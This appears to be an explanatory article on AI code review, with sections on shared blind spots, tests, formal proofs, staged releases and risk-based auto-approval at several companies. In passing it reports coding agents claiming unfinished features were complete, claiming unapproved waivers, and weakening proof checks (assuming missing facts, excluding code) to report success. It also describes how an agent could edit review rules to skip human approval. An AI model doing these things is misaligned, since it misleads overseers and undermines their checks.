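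The gain in speed is hard to interpret because the study divides the time to a decision by the size of the change. A change that takes a day counts as 10 days per 1,000 lines if it has 100 lines, but only 5 if it has 200. In the two groups that got faster, people more often used agents on larger changes, so some of the gain may come from the size of the changes rather than shorter waits. The study also has no comparison group of projects that never adopted AI review, so other developments over those four years could have contributed.

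The warning signs, which the paper calls review smells, are six features of the review process. They include a wait of more than two days, a change of more than 500 lines, and one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. More than 80 percent of pull requests had at least one of these signs before any AI took part, so a reader can learn little about a particular review from the fact that it has one.

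Most of the difference between human and AI review came from the last sign, reliance on the same reviewer, which appeared in 16 percent of reviews by people alone and 53 percent of those that involved agents. But a tool that runs on every pull request reviews all of every author's changes, so it meets the definition automatically. The result doesn't show that AI reviewers catch fewer bugs than people. The sign is still worth counting, because a project that sends everything to the same reviewer will keep missing whatever that reviewer can't detect.

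In the same study, when an agent began the review or several agents took part, agents did the inspection in 75 to 95 percent of the pull requests, usually by posting a summary, and a person then added one short comment. In one case, the person wrote that they couldn't reproduce the bug but that the fix looked reasonable, and the project merged it. By contrast, when earlier language-model reviewers joined a discussion that people had started, people wrote a median of four comments per review, compared with two when no AI was involved.

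This may explain part of the increase in speed, since a person who relies on the agent's summary has less to read. Relying on it does no harm if the agent has found the important bugs, but if it hasn't, a good summary may make the person less likely to look for them. Zhong and colleagues did not count the bugs that got through, so their data can't show which happened more often.

### Can a model check its own work?

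A model may well find mistakes in its own code, as people do when they return to their own writing a week later. The reviewing agent starts without the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code, so it hasn't inherited that agent's assumptions, and it is instructed to look for faults instead of finishing the task. When Anthropic announced Code Review, one developer quoted by InfoQ objected, reasonably but too broadly, that Claude would be reviewing code that Claude had written, and said this fell short of a minimum safety standard.

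Repeating a review helps catch bugs that were missed at random. If each of five reviewers has a 20 percent chance of missing a given bug, and their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03 percent.

Reviewers that run on the same model also have misses in common. The model may not know that a certain library function behaves oddly, for example, and every copy of it will then accept code that uses the function wrongly. Suppose such a blind spot covers a share *b* of all bugs, and each reviewer misses the remaining bugs independently with probability *q*. The share that *n* reviewers all miss is

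*b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*ⁿ

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but does not change *b*. In both columns of the table, each reviewer alone misses 20 percent of bugs. In the right-hand column, half of those misses come from a shared blind spot, so *b* is 10 percent and *q* is 11.1 percent.

| Number of reviewers | Bugs missed if all misses are independent | Bugs missed with a shared 10 percent blind spot |
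|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The second review is still worth having because it removes almost half of the misses, but further reviews by the same model add almost nothing. A team that looked only at how often its five reviewers agreed would be too confident, because the reviewers also agree when they all miss a bug in the blind spot.

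The same applies to the votes on each finding. If the verifiers share a mistaken belief about the code, they will all vote to reject a real bug that a searching agent found, so a unanimous vote is strong evidence only if the verifiers could have disagreed.

The size of the blind spot is an invented number here, but a team can estimate how closely two reviewers' misses are related. It can plant bugs, run both reviewers and count how many bugs both miss. If each reviewer misses a share *m*, then

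share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. With *m* at 20 percent, both miss 4 percent of the bugs if *r* is zero and 20 percent if *r* is 1. The 11.1 percent in the table corresponds to an *r* of about 0.44. The measurement needs a fair number of bugs, because in a test with 50 of them, the difference between 4 and 11 percent is only three or four bugs.

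### Adding a second model

An AI reviewer from another company may miss different bugs. If two models each miss 10 percent of bugs and their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of bugs get past both. If the second model also misses half of the bugs the first one misses, 5 percent do. Some overlap is likely, because AI companies train their models on much of the same public code and writing, and because some bugs are hard for any reader to spot.

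paddo's own tests illustrate both points. They replay real changes from a working codebase, ask a model to write the code again, and grade the result with the tests that came with the original fix. On one change, Anthropic's Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. If Opus had failed at random with a probability of 20 percent, four failures in a row would happen about once in 600 attempts. On another change, every model from every company failed. These are errors in writing code, not in reviewing it, and paddo may have picked the most striking examples. Still, they show the kind of repeated failure that more runs of the same model can't correct.

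paddo also has a second model, from another company, review changes after Claude has done so. In a log covering about five weeks in September and October 2026, 51 of these reviews were of changes that Claude had already reviewed. The second model found at least one bug that held up in 45 of them, and a serious one in 29. One of the bugs counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

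These numbers illustrate how a second model can help, but they don't measure how much it adds. The 29 reviews with serious bugs cover only about ten changes, and 12 of those reviews come from a single large pull request. Claude had reviewed at a medium setting. Some of the bugs may be new, because developers added code between the two reviews. Most importantly, paddo didn't run Claude a second time for comparison. With the numbers in the table, a first review misses 20 of every 100 bugs. A second review by the same model would find 9 of those 20, and one by a model whose misses are unrelated to the first model's would find 16. Either kind of second review could produce a log full of bugs that Claude had missed.

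A fair test would give each method the same number of reviews on the same set of known bugs, for example by comparing two reviews by one model with one review by each of two models. It should also count false alarms, since a second model will raise some of its own. If developers have to investigate more false alarms, the second model adds to the work that AI review was meant to reduce.

paddo keeps the false alarms down by having Claude check every finding from the second model and discard those it considers wrong. That saves human time but may bring back the original problem. If Claude missed a bug because it misunderstands the code, it may reject the other model's correct report for the same reason, and the log will record a false alarm. Some of the findings that Claude discarded could therefore have been real. Where the two models disagree about something serious, a better way to settle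 it is to write a test that would fail if the bug were real, and run it.

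## Which checks can run before the pull request or after the merge?

Teams can move several of a reviewer's jobs out of the review, either to checks that run while the agent is still working or to safeguards that limit the damage once the code is live. For example, if a test settles a disagreement between two AI reviewers, the team could have run it before either of them saw the change. Each check misses some kinds of fault, and most work only if somebody has stated what the code should do.

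### Agreeing on the plan first

Some teams have a person approve a short plan before the agent starts, because a bad idea is easiest to reject before anyone builds it. In the online shop, the plan would have to state whether the 50-euro limit for free delivery applies before or after the discount, and someone who knows what the shop promised could answer that in a minute. Agreeing on a plan replaces much of the design review that would otherwise happen after the code is written. It also brings back early discussion, which developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues said has become rarer.

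Anthropic's training material recommends that teams save the specification and the plan as files next to the code, so that later checks can use them. Its example is a panel that shows an insurer's customers the status of their claims. The plan was to store the status, because the insurer's older claims system accepts only 50 requests a second, but the new code requested it again every time the page redrew. An AI reviewer that had read the plan reported the problem. A person looking only at the diff would have had no reason to know about the limit.

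A person who approves an agent's plan still needs other evidence that the code follows it. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from the documentation. The agents listed every documented behaviour, drew up a design and asked a human operator about anything unclear. But many unclear points emerged only once the agents were writing code and features began to interact. The agents also departed from the plan. In their version of `less`, a program for paging through text, they never built a scrolling mechanism that the plan correctly required, so several options did nothing. They skipped other features, claiming waivers that nobody had approved.

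### Types and static analysis

A type labels the kind of value a piece of code expects, such as a number or a date, and a type checker compares these labels across the program before it runs. In the earlier example, the delivery-fee function began to return cents while the invoice page still expected euros. If both are plain numbers, the type checker accepts the change. If the shop has defined euros and cents as separate types, the program won't build until someone corrects the invoice page, and the agent gets an exact error message within seconds.

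Static analysis also examines code without running it, but looks for known patterns of error, such as a customer's text going straight into a database command. Formatters rewrite the layout of code to a standard. Danjou credits the Go language's formatter with ending a class of review comments, and argues that the best reviewers look for ways to make their own comments unnecessary. These tools take over the repetitive part of keeping code tidy, but a formatter can't detect a misleading function name.

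AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, recommends running fixed checks like these beside AI review. They give the same result every time they run on the same code, so a team can safely let them block a merge. However, they don't check whether the program does what it is meant to do. For example, code that applies the free-delivery limit in the wrong order still passes a type check. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such faults as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

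### Tests that the agent has to run

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Reviewers then don't have to look for faults that show up on those inputs. Tests are especially good at catching changes that break existing features. A team can require the agent to run the tests and show the output before it opens a pull request, so that reviewers don't receive changes that plainly fail. CI should still rerun the tests, because agents' own reports are unreliable. Shafique and colleagues saw agents declare a feature complete when they had written only part of it or a placeholder.

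Passing the existing tests is weak evidence that new code works if those tests never run it. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents. Half of those that changed the program itself left its tests unchanged. Among the merged pull requests that the team could run, existing tests executed 61.5 percent of the changed lines in Java projects but 27 percent in Python projects. In 65 percent of the Python pull requests, existing tests executed none of the changed lines.

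Agents' own tests helped less than you would expect from how many they wrote. Where agents supplied tests, the average share of changed lines run during testing rose from 71 to 86 percent in Java and from 25 to 35 percent in Python. But in Python, more than three quarters of these pull requests showed no gain, usually because the new tests ran other code. Coverage was weakest for error handling, the code that runs when something goes wrong, and tests missed 81 percent of such lines in Python. Even a few untested lines of this kind matter, because they run when, for example, a payment service is down.

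A test can run a line of code without checking that the result is correct. The agents' version of less, a program for viewing text, accepted eleven options and then ignored them. The faults survived four rounds of auditing by agents and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The agents' version of make, a program that builds other software, passed all the tests that agents had written for it and more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues found the missing features by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and the repairs took about another week. When they fed random inputs to the ten finished programs, the programs were typically as reliable as the human-written originals, with fewer memory errors but more hangs.

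Asking an agent for more tests does not solve the problem. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts to fix real problems in Python projects. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4 percent of its attempts and solved 72 percent of the problems, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 98 percent and solved 63 percent. Because other differences between the models could explain this gap, the researchers also changed the instructions to encourage or discourage test writing. The number of problems each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, which chance could explain. Most of the tests printed values more often than they checked them, which suggests that agents use them largely to explore the code. Such tests may help the agent, but they give a reviewer little evidence that the code is right.

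### When the tests repeat the mistake

An agent that has misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again when it writes the tests. Suppose it wrongly checks the free-delivery limit after applying the discount. It reads its own code, works out that a customer whose basket is reduced from 55 to 48 euros must pay for delivery, and writes a test that expects the delivery charge. The test passes and makes the mistake look intentional.

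*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers planted faults in 145 past pull requests from three Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote tests for each change without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 percent of the model's tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8 percent exposed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code.

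Even those few would usually be lost in practice, because tools that generate tests usually discard any test that fails on the current code, and a test can expose a fault only by failing. After several later changes to the projects, 83 to 91 percent of the tests that had passed only with a fault present still did so. Correcting such a fault will make a test fail, and an agent instructed to make every test pass could then put the fault back. The planted faults were the kind that gets past CI, but they were small mechanical edits, so the rates may differ for real mistakes.

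The model in this experiment worked mainly from the code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) avoids this by keeping the inputs of a generated test but having the model write the expected result from a description of the task. A team can do the same for a whole set of tests by giving a second agent the approved plan but not the code. If both agents run on the same model, they may still misread the plan in the same way. Outside evidence is stronger, such as tests from an earlier version of the program or, as with make, the results of running the program on real work.

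Mutation testing measures whether tests would detect a fault. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as turning "over 50 euros" into "50 euros or more", and runs the tests. If they all still pass, no test checks a basket of exactly 50 euros, and the agent can add one. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test can detect them, and someone has to identify these. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) creates its faults by fixed rules, so that they don't depend on the model under test. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that scores agents' tests partly by mutation testing, found that better models write fewer, more precise tests.

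A test suite can score well in mutation testing and still assert the wrong results. The mistaken test for the 48-euro basket would detect a change in the limit just as reliably as a correct one. Mutation testing exposes careless tests, but finding mistaken ones requires checking their expected results against a source other than the code.

### Rules that hold for every input

In property-based testing, a developer or an agent states a rule that should always hold, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs to look for one that breaks it. For the shop, the rule might be that a discount code never makes an order more expensive. Suppose delivery costs 5 euros and the software checks the free-delivery limit after applying the discount. A 5 percent discount reduces a 52-euro basket to 49.40 euros, which is below the limit, so the customer pays 54.40 euros with delivery. The tool would soon find such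 a basket, which the agent and the reviewer may not have considered, though someone would still have to decide what the shop should do about it.

Agents can also look for rules to test themselves. The instructions in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) tell an agent to study a piece of code, propose rules it finds evidence for, write tests for the most promising ones and report any failures. The agent then does some of the reviewer's search for unusual cases. However, it may infer wrong rules from faulty code, and generated inputs can miss a fault that appears only with a rare combination of values.

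A formal proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. Someone states the requirement in a mathematical language, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step of the argument that the code meets it. Writing these proofs used to take experts years, but agents now do it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how Philipp supervised agents that wrote and proved security software. One encryption component took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one.

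When code has been proved to meet its specification, reviewers don't have to read it for the faults the proof rules out. They read the specification instead, which saves a lot of time if the specification is short. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of a compression program with a proof that decompressing a file always returns the original. That requirement fits in one sentence, however long the program is. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected the difficulty to move to the specification once proofs became easy to produce, and the results since then support this.

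*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a method in which a model writes simple programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs for one benchmark, but about 95 percent of those stated no requirement for the result. The model had never been asked to state one, so the verifier had proved only basics, such as that the program eventually stops. A weak requirement helps little. For example, if a function should return the largest number in a list but the specification only rules out negative results, a function that always returns zero passes. The paper's own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, yet 11 to 15 percent of its proved programs still failed hidden tests.

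Philipp's project had such a gap. The agent's code swapped two fields when it calculated a key for encrypted connections. All the proofs passed because none of them covered the order of the fields, and the initial exchange with another program worked. The fault appeared only when the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, a widely used program that other people had written. Timing is another gap, because code can return the right answer and still leak a secret key through the time it takes. De Moura (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a proof would catch such a leak where tests and reviewers miss it, but the specification has to cover timing. Philipp's did not, so he measured timing with separate tools.

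A proved program can also be useless in practice. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that completed proofs for 93 percent of the tasks in one Dafny benchmark. On a harder set of 100 programming problems, it proved 52 solutions, but only 6 of them passed the original tests after conversion to Python. Of the rest, 44 ran too slowly and 2 used too much memory. Some of the slowness may come from the conversion, but the proofs did not cover speed.

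The software that a proof relies on needs checking too. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, fed random inputs to a compression program that had been proved correct and found a memory fault in the system that runs Lean programs. The proofs for the 123 libraries apply only to 239 particular entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a model of the computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

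Agents will also weaken a check if that is the easiest way to pass it. When Philipp's agent couldn't complete some proofs, it told the prover to assume the missing facts and reported success. After a new rule banned this, it excluded parts of the code from proof instead. A team that relies on proofs therefore has to control who may change the specification and the prover's settings. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents built the proofs, but people kept authority over the specifications.

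People are also still better than agents at choosing the concepts that keep a specification readable. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), agents described a file system by the raw contents of the disk, and could not finish the proofs until the researchers made them use concepts such as files and directories. Proof suits encryption, compression and file systems, where people can say exactly what is correct. Keles doubts that proof will ever cover the user-facing parts of software, such as the layout of a checkout page, which have no precise definition of correctness.

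### From the merge to the first users

A merge queue prevents many of the conflicts that Uber's engineers measured between changes that had each passed their tests. It takes approved changes in order, combines each one with the latest shared code and the changes ahead of it, and runs the tests on the result. The change merges only if the tests pass. Reviewers then don't have to guess how a change will interact with others still waiting to merge, but the queue can't detect faults that the tests miss.

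A merge queue can itself become a bottleneck. If the tests take 20 minutes and the queue handles one change at a time, it can merge at most 72 changes a day. Testing eight changes together is faster, but if each has a 5 percent chance of failing, the batch passes only 66 percent of the time. When it fails, the queue has to find which change caused the failure. Uber's queue predicted which changes would pass and tested several likely combinations at once. Danjou, whose company sells merge queues, argues that a team afraid to let trivial changes merge automatically has a problem with its tests, not with its reviews.

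Many large companies used to add another approval at this point, from a board or a senior manager outside the team. In a 2019 survey by Google's DORA programme, before coding agents existed, organisations that required such approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers, and DORA found no evidence that more formal approval went with fewer failed changes. This suggests that an approver far from the code adds delay without adding much safety, though it is only a correlation, and companies with fragile software may be more likely to set up a board. DORA recommended that colleagues review changes during development instead, so the findings are not evidence against code review.

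After a merge, a team can use a staged release, which gives the change to a small share of users first and widens the share if nothing breaks. A feature flag lets the team turn the new code on or off without another release. Meanwhile, monitoring software compares error rates, speed and completed orders with those of the old version, and can switch the change off automatically. These safeguards observe how the code affects real users, so they can catch some defects that reviewers would otherwise have to find. They also catch problems that no reviewer could see in a diff, such as a server that runs out of memory after an hour.

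The benefit is easy to calculate when the time to find a fault stays the same:

harm = orders per hour × share of users exposed × share of their orders that fail × hours until the change is off

Suppose the shop takes 12,000 orders an hour and a new version breaks every checkout. If monitoring switches that version off after ten minutes, 2,000 orders fail in a full release, compared with 100 in a release to 5 percent of users.

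Rare faults take longer to find when fewer users have the new code, which can cancel the benefit of a staged release. If a fault breaks one order in 1,000 and the alarm needs ten failures, a full release triggers it after about 50 minutes. A release to 5 percent of users takes almost 17 hours to trigger it, and ten customers have lost their orders in both cases. If the shop widens the release after one hour, there is a 55 percent chance that no order has failed yet. Staged release therefore protects very well against sudden, obvious failures but much less well against subtle ones. It does not protect against a fault that nobody measures, such as new code that charges each customer one euro too little while every order completes and the error rate stays flat.

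Watching a release also takes time, so agents can create a queue at this step too. If each change has to run by itself for an hour with its first users, the team can release at most 24 a day. Releasing several together saves time but makes it harder to tell which one caused a problem. Separate flags help, because the team can show each change to a different group and switch off only the faulty one. But ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations of old and new code, far more than anyone will test, and developers have to remember to remove the flags later.

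### Harm that a revert can't undo

Switching off a broken version of the checkout ends the harm, and most of the affected customers can order again. However, a revert doesn't undo what the new code has already done. If the new version sent customers' addresses to the wrong people, those people still have the addresses. Limiting the release to 5 percent of users may not limit such a leak to 5 percent of the data, because the few servers that run the new code can usually read the whole customer database.

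Changes to a database can destroy information that the old code needs. If a change deletes the column that holds delivery instructions, reverting it brings back the code that reads the column but not the instructions. A backup restores only the data that existed when it was made. Lorica mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by quietly no longer storing data, and its version passed the tests. In live use, a revert would have made the database store data again but would not have recovered what customers had entered in the meantime. A common precaution is to split a deletion into steps, where the team first adds the new column, then moves the code over to it, and deletes the old one weeks later as a separate change. Only the last step is irreversible, so a careful reader can concentrate on that.

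Security holes are different because the harm depends on an attacker. A function that lets one customer open another's invoices causes no errors, so monitoring won't detect it until someone misuses it, and perhaps not even then. Even if only some users get the new version, an attacker can keep trying until they are among them. For such changes, a check before the merge is far more useful than a quick revert after it.

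A program's design can also decay slowly, even if no single change is one the team would want to revert. Each of fifty changes may add its own way of calculating a price, pass every test and cause no incident. By the time the duplication makes work difficult, hundreds of later changes depend on it, and removing it is a separate project. Static analysis can find copied code, but recognising that two different functions serve the same purpose takes a person or agent with a view of the whole program.

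### How the layers add up

Every check misses some faults, so teams combine several. Suppose code with 100 faults goes through tests that catch 50 percent of them, then an AI reviewer that catches 40 percent of the rest, then a staged release that catches 50 percent of what remains. The tests leave 50 faults, the reviewer leaves 30, and the staged release leaves 15. The 15 faults caught during the staged release have already affected a few users, so only the 70 caught before it do no harm.

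This calculation assumes that the checks miss faults independently, which is unlikely. In the next table, which also uses invented numbers, half of the 100 faults are slips in the code and half are misunderstood requirements. Each check alone catches the same share of all the faults as before, but all three are much better at finding slips.

| Check | Slips caught | Misunderstandings caught | All faults caught |
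|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| AI reviewer | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Staged release | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Faults left after all three | 0.3 of 50 | 32.4 of 50 | 32.7 of 100 |

About 33 faults now remain instead of 15, and nearly all of them are misunderstandings. In the worst case, the weaker checks catch only faults that the strongest one also catches, and 50 remain. But if each check caught mainly what the others missed, the three together could catch all 100.

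The best addition is therefore a check that catches faults the existing checks tend to miss, even if it looks weak by itself. A second set of tests as good as the first would remove between three and four of the remaining 33 faults. A person who read only the plan, and caught half of the misunderstandings but none of the slips, would remove 16. A team can learn which kind of check it needs by recording, for each incident, which checks the fault passed and what would have exposed it.

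## How is it decided which changes still need a person?

When other checks catch much of what a reviewer would, a team can save its reviewers for the changes where a mistake would do the most harm. Teams do this by giving each change a risk tier, which sets how many people must approve it. In the simplest version, which has two tiers, an AI reviewer may approve low-risk changes by itself, and a person must approve the rest. Choosing the tier is the hard part because the team has to do it before anyone has read the change.

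### When a review is worth its cost

On cost alone, a team should require a person when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the change contains a serious fault, and *d* is the chance that a person catches a fault the other checks missed. *L* is the loss if the fault reaches users, and *c* is the cost of the review, including the delay. The left side is the average loss a review prevents.

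Suppose the online shop changes the layout of its order history page. The change has a 2 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, which would cost the shop $2,000, and a reviewer would catch the fault 30 percent of the time. Reviewing the change prevents an average loss of $12, so a $40 review isn't worth it. Now suppose the shop changes how it charges credit cards, with a 5 percent chance of a fault, a 40 percent chance that a reviewer catches it, and a loss of $50,000 if no one does. A $40 review of this change prevents an average loss of $1,000.

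Neither answer depends much on *d*. Reviewing the order history page would break even only if the reviewer caught every fault, while reviewing the credit card change pays as long as the reviewer catches more than 1.6 percent of them. For changes between these two, *d* matters more. With a 3 percent chance of a $10,000 loss, for example, the reviewer has to catch at least 13 percent of faults for the review to break even.

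Monperrus argues that human review is no longer worthwhile, because AI reviewers leave ever fewer faults for people to catch while a review costs as much as before. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow for every change. In the credit card example, *p* × *d* would have to fall by a factor of 25 before the team should drop the review.

The burden of a review, *c*, also varies, rising with the length of the queue. For the earlier team that can review ten changes a day, one more change makes the others wait about 2 days longer in total if eight arrive daily, and about 9 days longer if nine do.

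The rule also counts only the faults that a review catches, not what colleagues learn from reading the code. A law or contract may require approval regardless of the calculation's result.

### Which numbers teams know

A team can estimate *c* fairly well from its review logs and salaries, and an average *p* from past incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 5 percent of the commits that Amazon's Prime Video put into production led to an incident that required a formal analysis. But an incident rate leaves out the faults that reviewers caught earlier. If people had reviewed all those commits and caught 40 percent of the serious faults, *p* before review would have been 8.3 percent.

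The loss is harder to estimate because a few disasters can account for most of it. If 99 faults in 100 cost $2,000 and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $12,000. A team with 30 faults on record has a 74 percent chance of never having seen a $1 million fault, in which case it would estimate the average at $2,000. Money is also a poor measure of harm that a revert can't undo, such as leaked addresses.

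Most teams can only guess *d*. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed faults that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular problem. *d* may also fall over time, since Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approve more of agents' changes as they gain experience with them.

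Few organisations collect the data that would improve these guesses. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, only 22 percent of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 68 percent said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. Most teams don't do the calculation, and instead sort changes by features that roughly indicate a high *p* or a high *L*.

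### Files, size and type

The easiest feature to check is which files a change touches. A fault in the code for logins, payments or encryption can do a lot of damage, so a team lists those files and requires a person to review any change to them. The right list differs between repositories. At Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, an AI system proposed a list for each repository and people then corrected it (North, 2026, *Review is the bottleneck now*).

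Some teams also decide by the size and type of a change. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) lists six conditions a change must meet to count as low-risk at Ona, a company that sells coding agents. It must have fewer than 1,000 changed lines and must not alter the message formats that programs share, the database structure, infrastructure and CI settings, login and permission rules, or audit logs and monitoring.

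The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. North gives the example of a twelve-line database change that locks a table of fifty million rows and takes the service down, while a 3,000-line change generated by a tool may be harmless. Kurup and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to recognise commits that had led to incidents. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect model. A model given only the amount of code changed scored 0.57, while one given only the structure and complexity of the code scored 0.81.

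A size limit can still be useful, because neither a person nor an AI reviewer can keep track of a very large change. Rewind sets its limit at around 10,000 lines for this reason and keeps it separate from the risk grade.

Other teams base the decision on several features of a change. At Customer.io, which sells messaging software, an AI system first grades how complex the change is, then raises that grade if the change touches a risky area such as permissions. It considers evidence of safety, such as tests or a feature flag, only after that. Bates explains in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that tests make a complex change more trustworthy but don't reduce its complexity.

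PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes a finer scheme, which the company is still testing. It sorts changes into fifty groups, based on ten kinds of work and five levels of impact, and each group can qualify for automatic approval separately. An AI model assigns each change to a group based on the agent's plan, then checks the assignment once the code is written, because a plan to edit a help page can turn into a change to the payment code.

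### Letting a model judge the risk

A team with enough past incidents can train a classifier, a model that learns which features of a change are associated with failure. Kurup and colleagues compared a trained classifier with a language model prompted to judge the risk, using 2,980 Prime Video commits, of which 149 had caused incidents. The classifier flagged about 127 commits, including 117 that had caused incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which saw six labelled examples, caught about as many but flagged roughly 740 commits, so people would have had to review nearly six times as many changes.

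The trained classifier still missed 32 risky commits, so 1.1 percent of the commits it labeled low risk caused incidents, compared with 5 percent of all commits. "Low risk" therefore means lower risk than average, and whether a 1.1 percent chance of an incident is low enough depends on *L*. Newer language models may do better than the one in this test.

Many teams start by using a language model to decide which changes need a person, because it needs no training data. Vercel, which hosts websites, describes its system in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. The model must quote lines from the change before it gives a risk level, so that it bases the level on the code rather than the change's title. Each assessment costs about five cents. Changes that touch more than 100 files, or any protected file, need human review whatever risk level the model gives.

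Vercel's classifier marks 92 percent of security changes and 93 percent of data integrity changes as high-risk. The other 7 or 8 percent can merge without human review unless a fixed rule stops them. The classifier also rates a change low-risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the code. It could therefore miss problems caused by missing code, such as a forgotten permission check, because there is no line to quote as evidence.

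Most respondents in the survey by Rahman and colleagues also took the change's author into account. The head of CodeRabbit told Kerner that he would sort changes by the damage they could do, regardless of who wrote them. But his company tracks the defects each engineer introduces and requires human review for engineers who ship risky changes without asking for it. Kurup and colleagues left out developers' records, partly for privacy.

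Anyone who can change the classifier can decide which changes skip human review. An agent that could edit the list of sensitive files, for example, could remove any file from the list and then change that file without a person's approval. For this reason, Rewind requires a person to approve every change to its reviewer's rules and instructions. Ona goes further and treats a switch to a different AI model as a policy change, which its head of product design and engineering must approve. It also forbids engineers to classify their own changes.

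### One gate from start to finish

Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* describes a complete gate and includes a shortened version of its file list. The post appeared on the forum Hacker News under the title "We don't require human review on most PRs anymore". Mirage's engineers had increased their output of code changes by 146 percent in a year, adjusted for headcount, and an engineer still had to approve every change.

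When someone opens a pull request at Mirage, and whenever it changes, a script compares the changed files with the list. The list covers infrastructure, CI settings, database migrations, access control, encryption and the code that keeps customers' data separate. It also includes the script, the list itself and the files that name outside software packages, since a new package can bring in someone else's malicious code. A single match makes the whole pull request high-risk.

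A high-risk change needs approval from a person other than its author. A low-risk change needs one approval, which can come from Claude. Claude reads the change, comments on specific lines and recommends approving it or requesting changes. A separate program reads the recommendation and submits the formal review. If the recommendation is at all ambiguous, such as "conditionally approve", the program requests changes. The gate also labels every change that Claude approved.

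Every week, people review all the changes with that label. Mirage's engineers therefore don't have to wait for a review before merging, but they may still have as much to read. The gate saves little labour if they read each change as carefully as before, and skimming would lose much of the protection. A fault can also be live for days before anyone looks for it. The weekly review does give Mirage a human judgment on every automatic approval, which most teams lack.

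One weakness of the file list is that any file not on it counts as low-risk. If the online shop used this gate and a developer created a new file for gift-card payments, changes to that file would count as low-risk until someone remembered to list it. Under PagerDuty's policy, by contrast, work that no rule covers still needs a person.

### Meta's automatic approvals

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a much larger system. Over a year, the number of significant lines per human-merged change rose by 105.9 percent, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer produced about three times as much code as a year earlier. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the growth to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large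 groups had thousands waiting for review.

RADAR relies partly on a Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident. Meta built the score from its Llama language model and has used it to let developers ship code during periods when they previously couldn't (Meta, 2025). *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) reports that the riskiest 10 percent of changes by this kind of score included over 40 percent of those that caused outages. Adams and colleagues give 60 percent as an example. The score helps reviewers choose what to read closely, but in that example the other 40 percent of incidents would still come from changes outside the high-risk group.

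RADAR's conditions for automatic approval depend on where a change comes from.

| Source of the change | Risk score | Main other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed script that makes the same edit in many places | Not used | People have approved the script |
| AI-written edits in many places | Safest 20% by default | AI reviews each change |
| An agent following a saved set of instructions | Safest 20%, or 50% with a strong record | No incidents and few reverts in 60 days, a daily limit, AI review |
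| A human author | Safest 5% by default | Eligible author, no excluded files, AI review |

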